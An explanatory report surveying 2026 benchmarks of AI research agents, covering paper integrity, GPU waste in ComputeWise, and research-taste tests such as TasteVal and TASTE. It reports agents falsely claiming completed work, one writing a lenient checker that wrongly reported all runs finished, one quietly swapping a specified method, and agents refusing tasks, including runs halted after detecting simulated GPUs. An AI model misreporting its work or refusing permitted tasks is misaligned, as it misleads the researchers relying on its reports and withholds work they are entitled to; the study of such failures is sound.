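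The scientists provided the research direction and wrote down in advance what a good paper must contain. The agent received this direction and these requirements, along with the original paper and its code and data. It had no time limit, and the software restarted it up to five times if it stopped before it judged its work complete. A GPT-6 Astra judge then checked each paper's integrity and completeness, and whether it met the scientist's standard.

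None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, but the share of individual conditions that papers satisfied rose a good deal, as results from a selection of the models show.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Scientist's other conditions met | Papers that passed every integrity condition | Papers with false claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
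| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The failure of all 135 papers overstates how bad they were, because missing a single condition failed a paper. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 unrelated conditions would meet all of them only 21% of the time. The most common fault, found in 128 papers, was inadequate files or records, such as a missing timestamped plan. A scientist could forgive that if the result was good, but 83 papers also missed the scientific targets. Even when Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the conditions, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's standard on only four of its 15 problems.

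GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also ranked first among the agents that wrote them, so it may have favoured its own. Lee and colleagues compared its judgments with the scientists' on papers by three other agents. Astra agreed with all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a paper had achieved its goal, but with only about two thirds of their points about scientific quality and impact that the conditions covered. Astra passed none of its own papers despite this possible bias, so the main result is more reliable than the ranking.

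Opus 4.8 had a good record for honesty in the shadow evaluations, but in Lee and colleagues' study, its nine false claims of completed work in 15 papers suggest that it can be much less reliable in another setting. The comparison is imperfect because Lee and colleagues used a broader standard, which includes mistakes such as a mismatch between paper and code, and did not specially instruct their agents to distrust their subagents.

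Weak checking and poor backtracking appeared here too. Lee and colleagues audited 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 and had failed to backtrack in 34. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a checker that used the launcher's list instead of the plan, and which reported that all 41 runs were complete. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method had missed several of the scientist's targets but still wrote the paper.

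A smaller study in October, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), found agents making better use of criticism. The agents chose their own questions, and an AI critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run. The agents accepted most of these points and changed how they measured or compared their results in every run. One agent stopped measuring the smoothness of its data and instead counted false alarms and missed events, which is a much more useful test. But the criticism never led an agent to choose a different question.

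### One step in somebody else's project

Researchers more often ask an agent for the next step in a project than for a whole paper. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, November 2026) used 75 such requests from researchers' real sessions with AI agents. For each task, the agent received the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still applied, and the researcher's own project folder, including failed attempts and outdated versions. A judge model then checked the agent's work against a list of about 16 items.

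The best agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, met every item in 66.2% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 56.9%. Both met more than 90% of the individual items. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's failed attempts missed only one or two items.

Those one or two items could still ruin an experiment. In one task, the agent had to repair the training of a model that matches photographs to 3D scans. Two attempts got the training running again, with the model learning at each step. But one also replaced the distance measure that the research paper specified and changed how the program decided whether an image and a scan overlapped. A researcher who looked only at the training curve would have thought both repairs had worked, and might have used weeks of GPU time on the wrong method.

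Agents had about as much trouble running experiments as designing them. Averaged over seven models, they met every relevant item in 86% of cases for preparing data and software, 71% for writing code, 59% for designing experiments and 57% for running them. Running an experiment in an existing project takes judgement as well as engineering, because the agent has to read old logs and decide which saved version of a model to continue from. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than average, scoring 77% on running experiments and 73% on designing them.

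Newer models make fewer false claims and meet more of the conditions that scientists set, and the best of them complete most single steps correctly. There is much less evidence of progress on the main failure in the shadow evaluations, where agents settled on a weak approach and kept refining it. *Into the Unknown* and *ARE-bench* both give the agent a research direction, so it can score well on either without ever deciding to start again.

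More shadow evaluations would test this directly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run them on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Kapoor and Narayanan want to repeat them regularly with a core team that includes people who disagree with them. Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so a poor result from the public version would be weak evidence about what Anthropic's own researchers can do with the model.

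## How much GPU time do agents waste?

An agent can reach the right answer but use several times as much GPU time as it needed. Both Opus agents in the shadow evaluations left most of their money unspent, which costs a company little. Wasting reserved GPUs costs more, because nobody else can use them until the agent finishes.

Agents waste GPU time by leaving GPUs idle and by doing work that isn't needed to answer the question. Suppose the team studying near-copied web pages decides in advance to adopt a filter only if it keeps at least 80% of the text. A count that takes a few minutes shows that the strictest filter keeps 60%. If an agent trains on that version anyway, the three runs use 480 H100-hours and cannot change the decision. If it skips those runs but holds all 64 of the group's H100s idle for eight hours after the last useful run ends, it wastes 512 H100-hours.

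Operators usually monitor a cluster by its utilisation, the share of time the GPUs are busy. Utilisation would reveal the eight idle hours, but the three pointless runs would raise it. It can also overstate how busy a GPU is. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool can show 100% when a program uses only one of the 108 small processors in an Nvidia A100.

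### Replaying old experiments

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) measures idle time and unneeded work separately. A single test can hold four GPUs for most of a day, so the paper uses a simulated GPU instead of renting hundreds of GPU-days. The agent works on a computer that appears to have four H100s, or eight in one task. When its script starts a training run, the simulator finds a recording of the same run from a public source, waits as long as the original took, and returns the original's results. The results have to be real because the agent uses them to decide what to run next. Using recorded runs also means that the correct answer is known before the test starts.

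The benchmark's main measure is the time an agent takes to give a correct answer with the required evidence, divided by the time a careful schedule takes on the same GPUs. Three of the nine tasks require a complete table of results, so every job is necessary. The other six provide a decision rule, so an early result can make later jobs unnecessary.

| Task | GPU-hours on offer | GPU-hours needed | Share of GPU time needed / unneeded / idle |
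|---|---|---|---|
| Score eight ways of storing a language model's working memory, from a list of jobs | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% / 1% / 28% |
| The same, without the list | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% / 2% / 28% |
| Score 38 memory and text-generation set-ups on eight GPUs | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53% / 1% / 46% |
| Find which memory methods stay within 2 points of the uncompressed model | 36.1 | 9.0 | 23% / 38% / 39% |
| Choose among five training set-ups | 27.8 | 20.8 | 66% / 20% / 15% |
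| The same, with other recordings | 27.8 | 20.8 | 67% / 20% / 13% |
| Decide whether three optimizers differ reliably | 31.6 | 15.3 | 42% / 40% / 17% |
| Choose among nine optimizers | 70.6 | 15.4 | 22% / 69% / 9% |
| Choose among seven ways of filtering training data | 10.8 | 6.2 | 70% / 0% / 30% |

Eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted the tasks without any advice on using the GPUs. Over 148 runs, the GPUs spent 52% of their time on work needed for the answer, 22% on unnecessary work, and 26% idle. Of the 125 runs with a valid time, 32 took at least twice as long as the careful schedule, including nine that took more than four times as long. Even among the 24 runs that kept the GPUs busy at least 90% of the time, 16 took at least 1.25 times as long as the careful schedule, the level that Pakhomov and colleagues count as wasteful.

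### Fifty runs to choose an optimizer

The most wasteful task was choosing among nine candidate optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. A candidate could replace the existing optimizer only if training took at most 25% longer and the loss, a measure of prediction error, was at least 0.005 lower after 1,000 steps. The files offered 50 runs of 68 to 142 minutes each, five for the existing optimizer and five for each candidate.

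For eight of the nine candidates, the log of the first run showed between 3 and 27 minutes after the start that the candidate couldn't pass. A careful engineer would stop that run and never start the candidate's other four. This would cut eight runs short and remove 32, leaving ten to finish, five for the existing optimizer and five for the remaining candidate. On four GPUs, the whole job would take 4.0 hours.

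Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end. It chose the right optimizer, but a typical run took 19.0 hours, with the GPUs busy 93% of the time. The agent's tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) cost about $2, and the 76 GPU-hours it held would cost about $520 to rent. About 55 of those GPU-hours went to unnecessary work, and only five were idle. Ten minutes of planning before the first run would have cost less than $5 in idle GPU time.

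The 4.0-hour schedule is unfairly short because whoever wrote it knew which candidate would pass. Without that knowledge, it would take about 4.4 hours. A cautious researcher might also run every candidate five times, in case the first run was unlucky. Pakhomov and colleagues calculate that this would take only 6.5 hours if each run stopped as soon as its outcome was settled; Opus took almost three times as long.

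GPT-6 Astra did no better. Its fastest run kept the GPUs busy 98% of the time and took 18.1 hours. Across all models, nine of twelve attempts completed every available run.

### Starting the longest job too late

Most of the idle time occurred because the agent was waiting for one long job to finish and had nothing left to start. GPUs sitting empty while a job was ready to start accounted for only about 5% of the time.

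On the two tables of memory methods, one of the 40 evaluations takes 8.1 hours, and most of the others are far shorter. A good schedule starts the long one first and finishes everything in 9.06 hours. Agents tended to follow the order of the list, where the long evaluation came 36th. If it starts after four hours, the full set can't finish before 12.1 hours, a third longer than with the good schedule, and three of the four GPUs sit idle for much of the remaining time. Part of this loss was hard to avoid, because the agents had no file with the jobs' lengths. A short trial of each evaluation would have shown which was longest and used almost no GPU time, although the simulator made such trials unusually informative.

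The same model could also waste very different amounts of GPU time on the same work. Three Opus runs on the data-filtering task trained the same 16 models and answered correctly, but the fastest held the four GPUs for 1.74 hours (6.9 GPU-hours) and the slowest for 3.68 hours (14.7 GPU-hours). In the slowest run, the agent prepared each dataset with a single CPU process to keep the documents in their original order, and all four GPUs were idle for two hours between batches of training. In the third run, the agent waited 15 minutes after the last job before answering.

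No model was reliably careful. GPT-6 Astra matched the careful schedule when finding which memory methods stayed within 2 points, but took twice as long as the schedule when deciding whether three optimizers differed.

### Why reminders and a scheduler failed

Telling an agent to keep its GPUs busy works on simple lists of jobs. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given 14 short jobs, divided them among four GPUs in advance, so three GPUs ran out of work while jobs were still waiting for the fourth. It took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. Adding one sentence asking that no GPU sit idle reduced the ratio to 1.02. Using a scheduler, a program that starts the next job whenever a GPU is free, also reduced it, to 1.08.

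On the nine research tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues tried both remedies with Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Share of GPU time | No help | Reminder | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle while a job was ready | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with nothing to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |

Both remedies reduced the idle time they targeted, but that idle time was a small part of the waste. Unneeded work increased, mostly on the task with nine optimizers. Without a remedy, the two models made six attempts, and three of these launched fewer than 50 runs. Across both remedies, all twelve attempts launched 49 or 50. The reminder gave the agent a reason to finish every run, because it asked the agent to keep the GPUs busy "until all the runs are finished".

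Neither remedy specified which job to start first. On the tables of memory methods, agents typically started the 8.1-hour evaluation after 4.0 hours without help and after 5.6 hours with the reminder, so they finished even later. Asking for the work as fast as possible didn't solve the problem either, as the median ratio was 1.43 in eight runs with that instruction.

Pakhomov and colleagues cite two similar results from other benchmarks. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) reminded agents on MLE-bench of their hardware whenever utilisation was low, and scores fell. On ResearchGym, giving agents a tool for running jobs in parallel made results worse because they coordinated the jobs poorly.

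### Planning before the first run

Pakhomov and colleagues had more success with a harness, or scaffold, that makes the agent write a plan before any job starts. In the plan, the agent quotes the decision rule and lists every job the rule could require, with a guess at how long each will take. For each candidate, the agent also names the test that could rule it out with the least GPU time, and the candidate's other jobs wait until it passes that test. An ordinary program then runs the plan and calls the agent when there is a result to judge. If the agent rejects a candidate, the program stops that candidate's running jobs and deletes the rest from the queue.

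In one run, Sonnet had to find the memory methods that stayed within 2 points of the uncompressed model on every test. After half an hour, one method scored 59.96 on a short test, more than 2 points below the uncompressed model's 62.42. The agent rejected it seven seconds later, and the harness stopped one of the method's evaluations and cancelled two more, including one that takes 8.1 hours. Six methods failed early, which removed 21 of the 36 planned evaluations, and the agent answered after 4.5 hours. In a run without the harness, the same model launched all 40 evaluations and took 9.7 hours.

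Across five models, the harness cut the time spent beyond the careful schedule by 82%. The reduction was about 90% for the three Claude models, but 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. With four of the models, a typical run cost less than $15 in tokens, while the harness saved up to 57 GPU-hours, worth about $390. Astra's tokens cost up to $183 a run, which would cancel the saving on many tasks.

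An agent's plan can still waste GPU time. To decide whether three optimizers differ, an agent can check the results at a few points fixed in advance and stop once the answer is clear. Fixing the points and using a stricter test at each one reduces the risk of mistaking luck for a real difference. The careful schedule of checks stopped after 24 of 49 runs, but 17 of the agents' 48 plans used all 49. About half of those 17 deliberately chose a single test at the end, which is statistically sound but took twice as long. On the eight-GPU task, every plan's estimate for the longest job was too short, sometimes by a factor of twelve, so the program usually started that job late.

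The harness therefore leaves the agent with some of the judgements a researcher makes when choosing experiments. It also works only when the possible jobs are known at the start. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test experiments an agent invents while working.

### What the 52% does not measure

Agents wasted 48% of their GPU time on nine requests selected because the waste was persistent, so the figure doesn't show how much they waste in ordinary research. Pakhomov and colleagues began with 28 realistic requests, each designed around a way they expected agents to lose time. They dropped twelve because the agents wasted too little, four because the agents couldn't give supported answers, two because the reminder fixed the problem, and one because it nearly duplicated another. The twelve low-waste requests were half of the 24 that agents could answer, although 6 to 12 runs per request is thin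 evidence that waste on them is low.

No human engineers attempted the tasks, so the careful schedule describes what a good engineer could do with hindsight rather than what engineers do in practice. Pakhomov and colleagues also adjusted the harness on the same nine tasks they used to test it, so its results are probably better than they would be on new tasks.

It is debatable whether some of the "unneeded" work was really unneeded. In the two tasks with five training set-ups, the instructions asked for "each setup's mean", which an agent could reasonably take to include the set-up it had already rejected. When Pakhomov and colleagues reworded the instructions for one of these tasks, three models still took about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the careful schedule, but each model was run only twice.

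The simulation introduced errors. Two small evaluations sharing a simulated GPU each ran at half speed, but on a real GPU they ran at 82% to 89% of full speed. Correcting for this lowers Opus's typical ratio on one of the tables from 1.41 to 1.23, just below the level that counts as wasteful. Three runs also ended early because the agent worked out that the GPUs were simulated and refused to continue. Agents in other runs may have noticed without mentioning it.

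### Fixing the same bug again

Waste can also come from the scaffold. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied AIDE, the scaffold from the MLE-bench experiments, on nine tabular prediction tasks. AIDE explores a tree of programs, and when one crashes, only the attempt to repair it sees the error, so other branches can repeat the mistake. In the study, 46% of the programs AIDE wrote hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run.

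Au and colleagues added a shared list of known bugs and fixes, along with a rule to abandon branches that timed out. Repeated bugs fell to 7.8%. AIDE had failed to produce a valid submission in 17 of 90 runs, but with these changes it produced one every time. The number of gold medals rose from 22 to 38.

They also found that agents often stopped without tuning their models' settings, despite having plenty of time left. Instructions to tune them raised AIDE's average scores on seven of the nine tasks, but better tuning probably explains only part of the improvement. On the task with the largest gain, 0.388, six of the ten runs without the instructions produced a valid submission, and those six averaged 0.969. Counting the four failures as zero lowers the average to 0.581, and adding 0.388 brings it back to 0.969. The instructions apparently prevented failed runs on that task without improving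 the scores of successful ones.

Each of these runs lasted two hours and used CPUs and a small, older model, GPT-5-mini. Repeated bugs may be less of a problem for newer agents that work in one continuous session, since they can see their earlier errors. Brilliantov and colleagues found that one such agent did at least as well as four scaffolds that were more elaborate when all five used the same strong model.

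### Ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent spend about ten weeks on a cluster at University College Dublin, trying to improve an unusual design for an image-recognition network. It tested about a hundred ideas in some 150 jobs, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent submitted one job at a time and stopped until the result arrived, so it did not hold GPUs between jobs, and any waste came mostly from what it chose to run.

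The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, by 26.9 percentage points, and its first idea produced 21.4 of them. After thirteen ideas, only six of the next 29 changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points. In the last phase, on a much larger set of images, the agent tried 18 ideas and gained 0.26 points in total.

A failed experiment can still be useful by showing which ideas to drop. Some of the successes are doubtful. The agent kept one change that improved accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one image in CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every successful run, so luck could explain several of the smaller gains.

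The agent noticed when it was stuck but didn't act on it. In the last phase it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small variation. This was partly because the workflow made the agent keep a change if the score rose and undo it otherwise. The first long stretch ended when people gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change the code. They also spent one or two hours a day watching for failures. No human researcher worked on the same problem with the same compute, so the study can't show whether a person would have stopped sooner.

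Agents can keep real GPUs occupied if the software around them is good. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours to turn a small base model into a general assistant. A job-management system ran their experiments in the background and notified them as soon as a result arrived. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of about 3,300 GPU-hours, and GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent's decision less than 1% of the time. The final model averaged 67.3 on the tests the agents could see, against 66.5 for the developer's own version, and the two scored about the same on tests the agents didn't know about.

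GPU time in that project cost about $10,800, and the agents' tokens made up 9% of the total cost. Nobody has worked out how many of the 500 jobs were needed to get the result. All four agents settled on the same source of training data within the first hour and tried few alternatives, so some of their work may have been redundant.

### Clusters run by people

People waste a lot of GPU time too. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 319 GPUs at a university for ten days in 2024. On average the cluster used 29% of its computing capacity, although half of the jobs that needed several GPUs waited two days or more to start. A third of all jobs reached their time limit, and jobs that never used their GPU took up 2.8% of the reserved time. *DeepShare* (2026) reports average utilisation of 19.8% over a week on another university cluster, which had 219 GPUs. Researchers there submitted most jobs during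 the day, so agents that work through the night might raise utilisation.

Companies have had similar problems. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) examined about 96,000 jobs at Microsoft from late 2017. Jobs that failed or that users stopped took about 55% of the GPU time. Among successful jobs with usable records, an average of 62% of the GPU time went to the last 0.1% of improvement in the loss. That resembles the unneeded work in ComputeWise, though a tiny difference in loss can matter when a team is comparing two good methods.

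These figures don't show that agents use GPUs better than people. In ComputeWise, a simulated GPU counts as busy whenever a job is running on it, while Sheinberg and colleagues measured how much of each chip the job used. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that jobs people cancelled took 73.5% of the GPU time on a Japanese cluster for developing language models, but that time may not all have been wasted. Some of those people may have stopped a run once the answer was clear, which Opus failed to do with its nine optimizers.

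A fair comparison would give researchers and agents the same ComputeWise tasks. It would need no real GPUs, and the researchers could do other work while the simulated jobs ran.

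## Can agents choose the right experiments?

The agents in the shadow evaluations settled early on weak approaches, and agents on ComputeWise trained models whose results could no longer change the decision. Both groups chose their next experiments badly, and choosing them well is a large part of research taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, splits it into strategic taste (choosing the problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). The newest results on tactical taste are the strongest evidence that agents are catching up with people.

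### Choosing experiments without writing code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on designing experiments and interpreting the results, while another agent did the programming. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports what happened. The Coder isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. If an important detail is missing, the description goes back to the Researcher so that the Coder doesn't make the research decisions.

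Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no solutions leak into training data, but they published another they had decided not to use. The Researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small language model on the selection with a fixed program, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the languages. Every language counts equally, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, how much junk to filter out of the rest, and which of these questions to test first. The task is much like the study of near-copied web pages, except that somebody has already chosen the measure of success.

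Each attempt has a budget of 40 H100-hours and 120 hours of real time. After each submission, the Researcher sees a validation score, calculated on data held back for checking progress. The final result comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

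### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much compute a Researcher saves:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes one task with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model reaches 1 after 16. The model's multiplier is then 40/16 = 2.5. On a second task, the model finishes with a score of 0.8 after 40 hours. The expert reached 0.8 after 10 hours, so the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

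The overall figure is the geometric mean, which for these two tasks is √(2.5 × 0.25), or about 0.79. The ordinary average, about 1.4, would make the model look better than the expert, although it was further behind on the second task than ahead on the first.

The method stops working for very weak models because they may finish below the expert's first submission. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference of about the same age (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5) and convert the result into expert units.

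### Opus 5.5 against the best expert

The table shows some of the models. The final score is 0 for a deliberately weak starting solution and 1 for the best expert. It does not account for how much compute a model used.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
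| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 typically needed about 17 H100-hours to get what the best expert got from 40. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. It refused to do one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier on the other seven is similar, at 2.25. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly salary.

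More thinking also helped. Opus 5 scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking during each experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its compute efficiency rose by another 38%, though the interval for that gain includes zero. In these runs, it often predicted numerical results beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Agents on ComputeWise also wasted less when a harness made them plan this way.

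### Why compute efficiency grew faster than scores

Until December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually slows down. In this invented example, an expert's score rises quickly at first and then flattens out.

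| Expert's GPU-hours so far | Expert's score | Multiplier of a model that finishes at this score after 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1 |

A new model that finishes at 0.4 instead of 0.2 doubles the final score but increases the multiplier by only 50%. A later model that finishes at 1.0 instead of 0.8 increases the score by 25% and quadruples the multiplier.

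The real results follow the same pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, final scores grew 2.4-fold and the multiplier grew fourfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, scores grew only 1.6-fold, but the multiplier grew about eightfold. Part of the acceleration since December 2025 therefore probably comes from models reaching the flat part of the experts' curves, where experts need many more GPU-hours to get a slightly better result. The GPU-hours saved on these tasks are real, but the 3-month doubling time depends on the shape of those curves, which may be quite different for other research problems.

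The estimate for final scores is also imprecise, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months, so improvement in scores may have sped up somewhat without the statistical test detecting it.

### How far the result reaches

The interval around 2.3 reflects differences between tasks and between a model's own runs, but it treats the experts' results as fixed. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the best attempt on each task is on average the best of three, and the experts' results varied widely. If Jaffe and Sherburn had found someone for every task who needed half as much compute as their best expert, the multiplier would have fallen to 1.15. But they compare the model's typical run with the best human attempt, which favours the experts.

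Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring program on four tasks. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but it stayed ahead of the older Opus 4.5, whose multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

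Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. If the scorer really does give a twofold advantage, that is substantial, but it equals only about three months of progress at the recent rate. The experts always had the scorer and would presumably have done worse without it too.

Feedback on TasteVal is also unusually quick. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, or one for every 1.7 GPU-hours. A single training run in the near-copies example uses 160 H100-hours, four times the whole TasteVal budget. A Researcher with enough compute for only one or two such runs has to choose them well without having learned from twenty earlier ones.

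The experiments also run one after another on a single GPU. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that half the hardware would be enough, and it gives little information about how well a model would divide a thousand GPUs among simultaneous experiments.

The rules also prevent some common mistakes. A Researcher may not stop until it has used up the GPU budget, whereas the Opus agents in the shadow evaluations stopped with much of their money unspent. Time when the H100 sits idle doesn't count against the budget. The Coder writes the reports, and a monitor checks them for interpretation and leaked test scores. A TasteVal result is a number from a scoring program, so few of the false claims in agents' own papers could affect it.

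Even under these rules, the experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and rarely stopped one because the idea looked bad. These habits do little harm when the scorer has little noise, but they would hurt results in the near-copies study.

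The tasks didn't require much originality either. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 sort 540 of the models' submissions by how far they departed from published methods. Most submissions from less efficient runs followed a known recipe with adjusted settings, while most from better runs combined several known techniques. None contained a component new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% were combinations and 20% were known recipes. Forty hours on one GPU may leave little room for invention, so the result doesn't show whether the models could compete with people on problems that need it.

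Predicting how an experiment will turn out would let models skip those with obvious results, but they are improving more slowly at this. On 1,173 experiments from the main study, the best models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the score would stay the same) and the best prediction that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap in 2030. The recent gains in compute efficiency may therefore come more from reacting well to results than from predicting them.

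### The next step in a real project

Anthropic compared models with its own researchers on single decisions. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. Each model saw only what had happened before the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

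Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But the researcher had made a poor choice in every case, so a model could win with a suggestion that was just sensible. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

If detours make up a share *p* of all decisions, a model that wins 64% of the decisions on detours and 20% of the rest wins roughly 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) overall. This passes one half only when *p* is above about 0.68, so the model would choose better than researchers overall only if they were on a detour more than about two thirds of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how common detours are, but two thirds seems high for experienced researchers.

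The judge could see that the researcher's step had failed, which probably made the detours look worse than they did at the time. Nobody had carried out the model's step, which might also have failed. The judge was also a Claude model, though the 20% result suggests that it didn't simply favor the AI's answer. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same moments and presumably scored by the same judge. Anthropic presents the result as an early signal of improvement.

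### Judging proposals on paper

Before running any experiments, a researcher has to decide whether a project looks promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models predict what experienced researchers think of a proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

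Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in about 77% of the pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance with so few pairs. The other models were not distinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5, which slightly outperformed the best experts on TasteVal.

The contrast may come from feedback. A bad choice on TasteVal wastes an hour or two and the model can see the mistake in its next score, but on TASTE it gets no score. The models also had clear biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were instructed not to.

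However, TASTE measures agreement with experts, and the experts often disagreed. Before the discussions, when one researcher stated a preference, another shared it only 53% of the time. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, but more often the two expected different experimental results or weighed importance and feasibility differently. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussion, or about six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

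Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts could still have been right. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's studies, experts did carry out both AI-written and human-written ideas, and the early ratings poorly predicted the quality of the finished work.

Other benchmarks use different substitutes for the outcome. *TastyBench* tests whether models can tell which of two papers gathered citations faster. Frontier models were bad at this in 2025, but Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, together with the soundness scores that reviewers gave the papers. Those reviewers had read the finished papers, including the results, so the model has to predict a judgement that people made with much more information.

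### Pilots and past records

An agent that can't judge an idea on paper can try it on a small scale first. Suppose a team has ten filters for near-duplicates, two of which help, and a full test of each takes three runs, or 480 H100-hours. Testing all ten would take 4,800 H100-hours. A small pilot might use 48 H100-hours per filter, keep a good filter 80% of the time and keep a useless one 25% of the time. On average, 3.6 filters would go on to the full test, for a total of 2,208 H100-hours including the pilots. The team would save more than half the compute but lose an average of one good filter in five. A noisier pilot would lose more of them, and agents lose good ideas the same way when they drop an idea after one small run.

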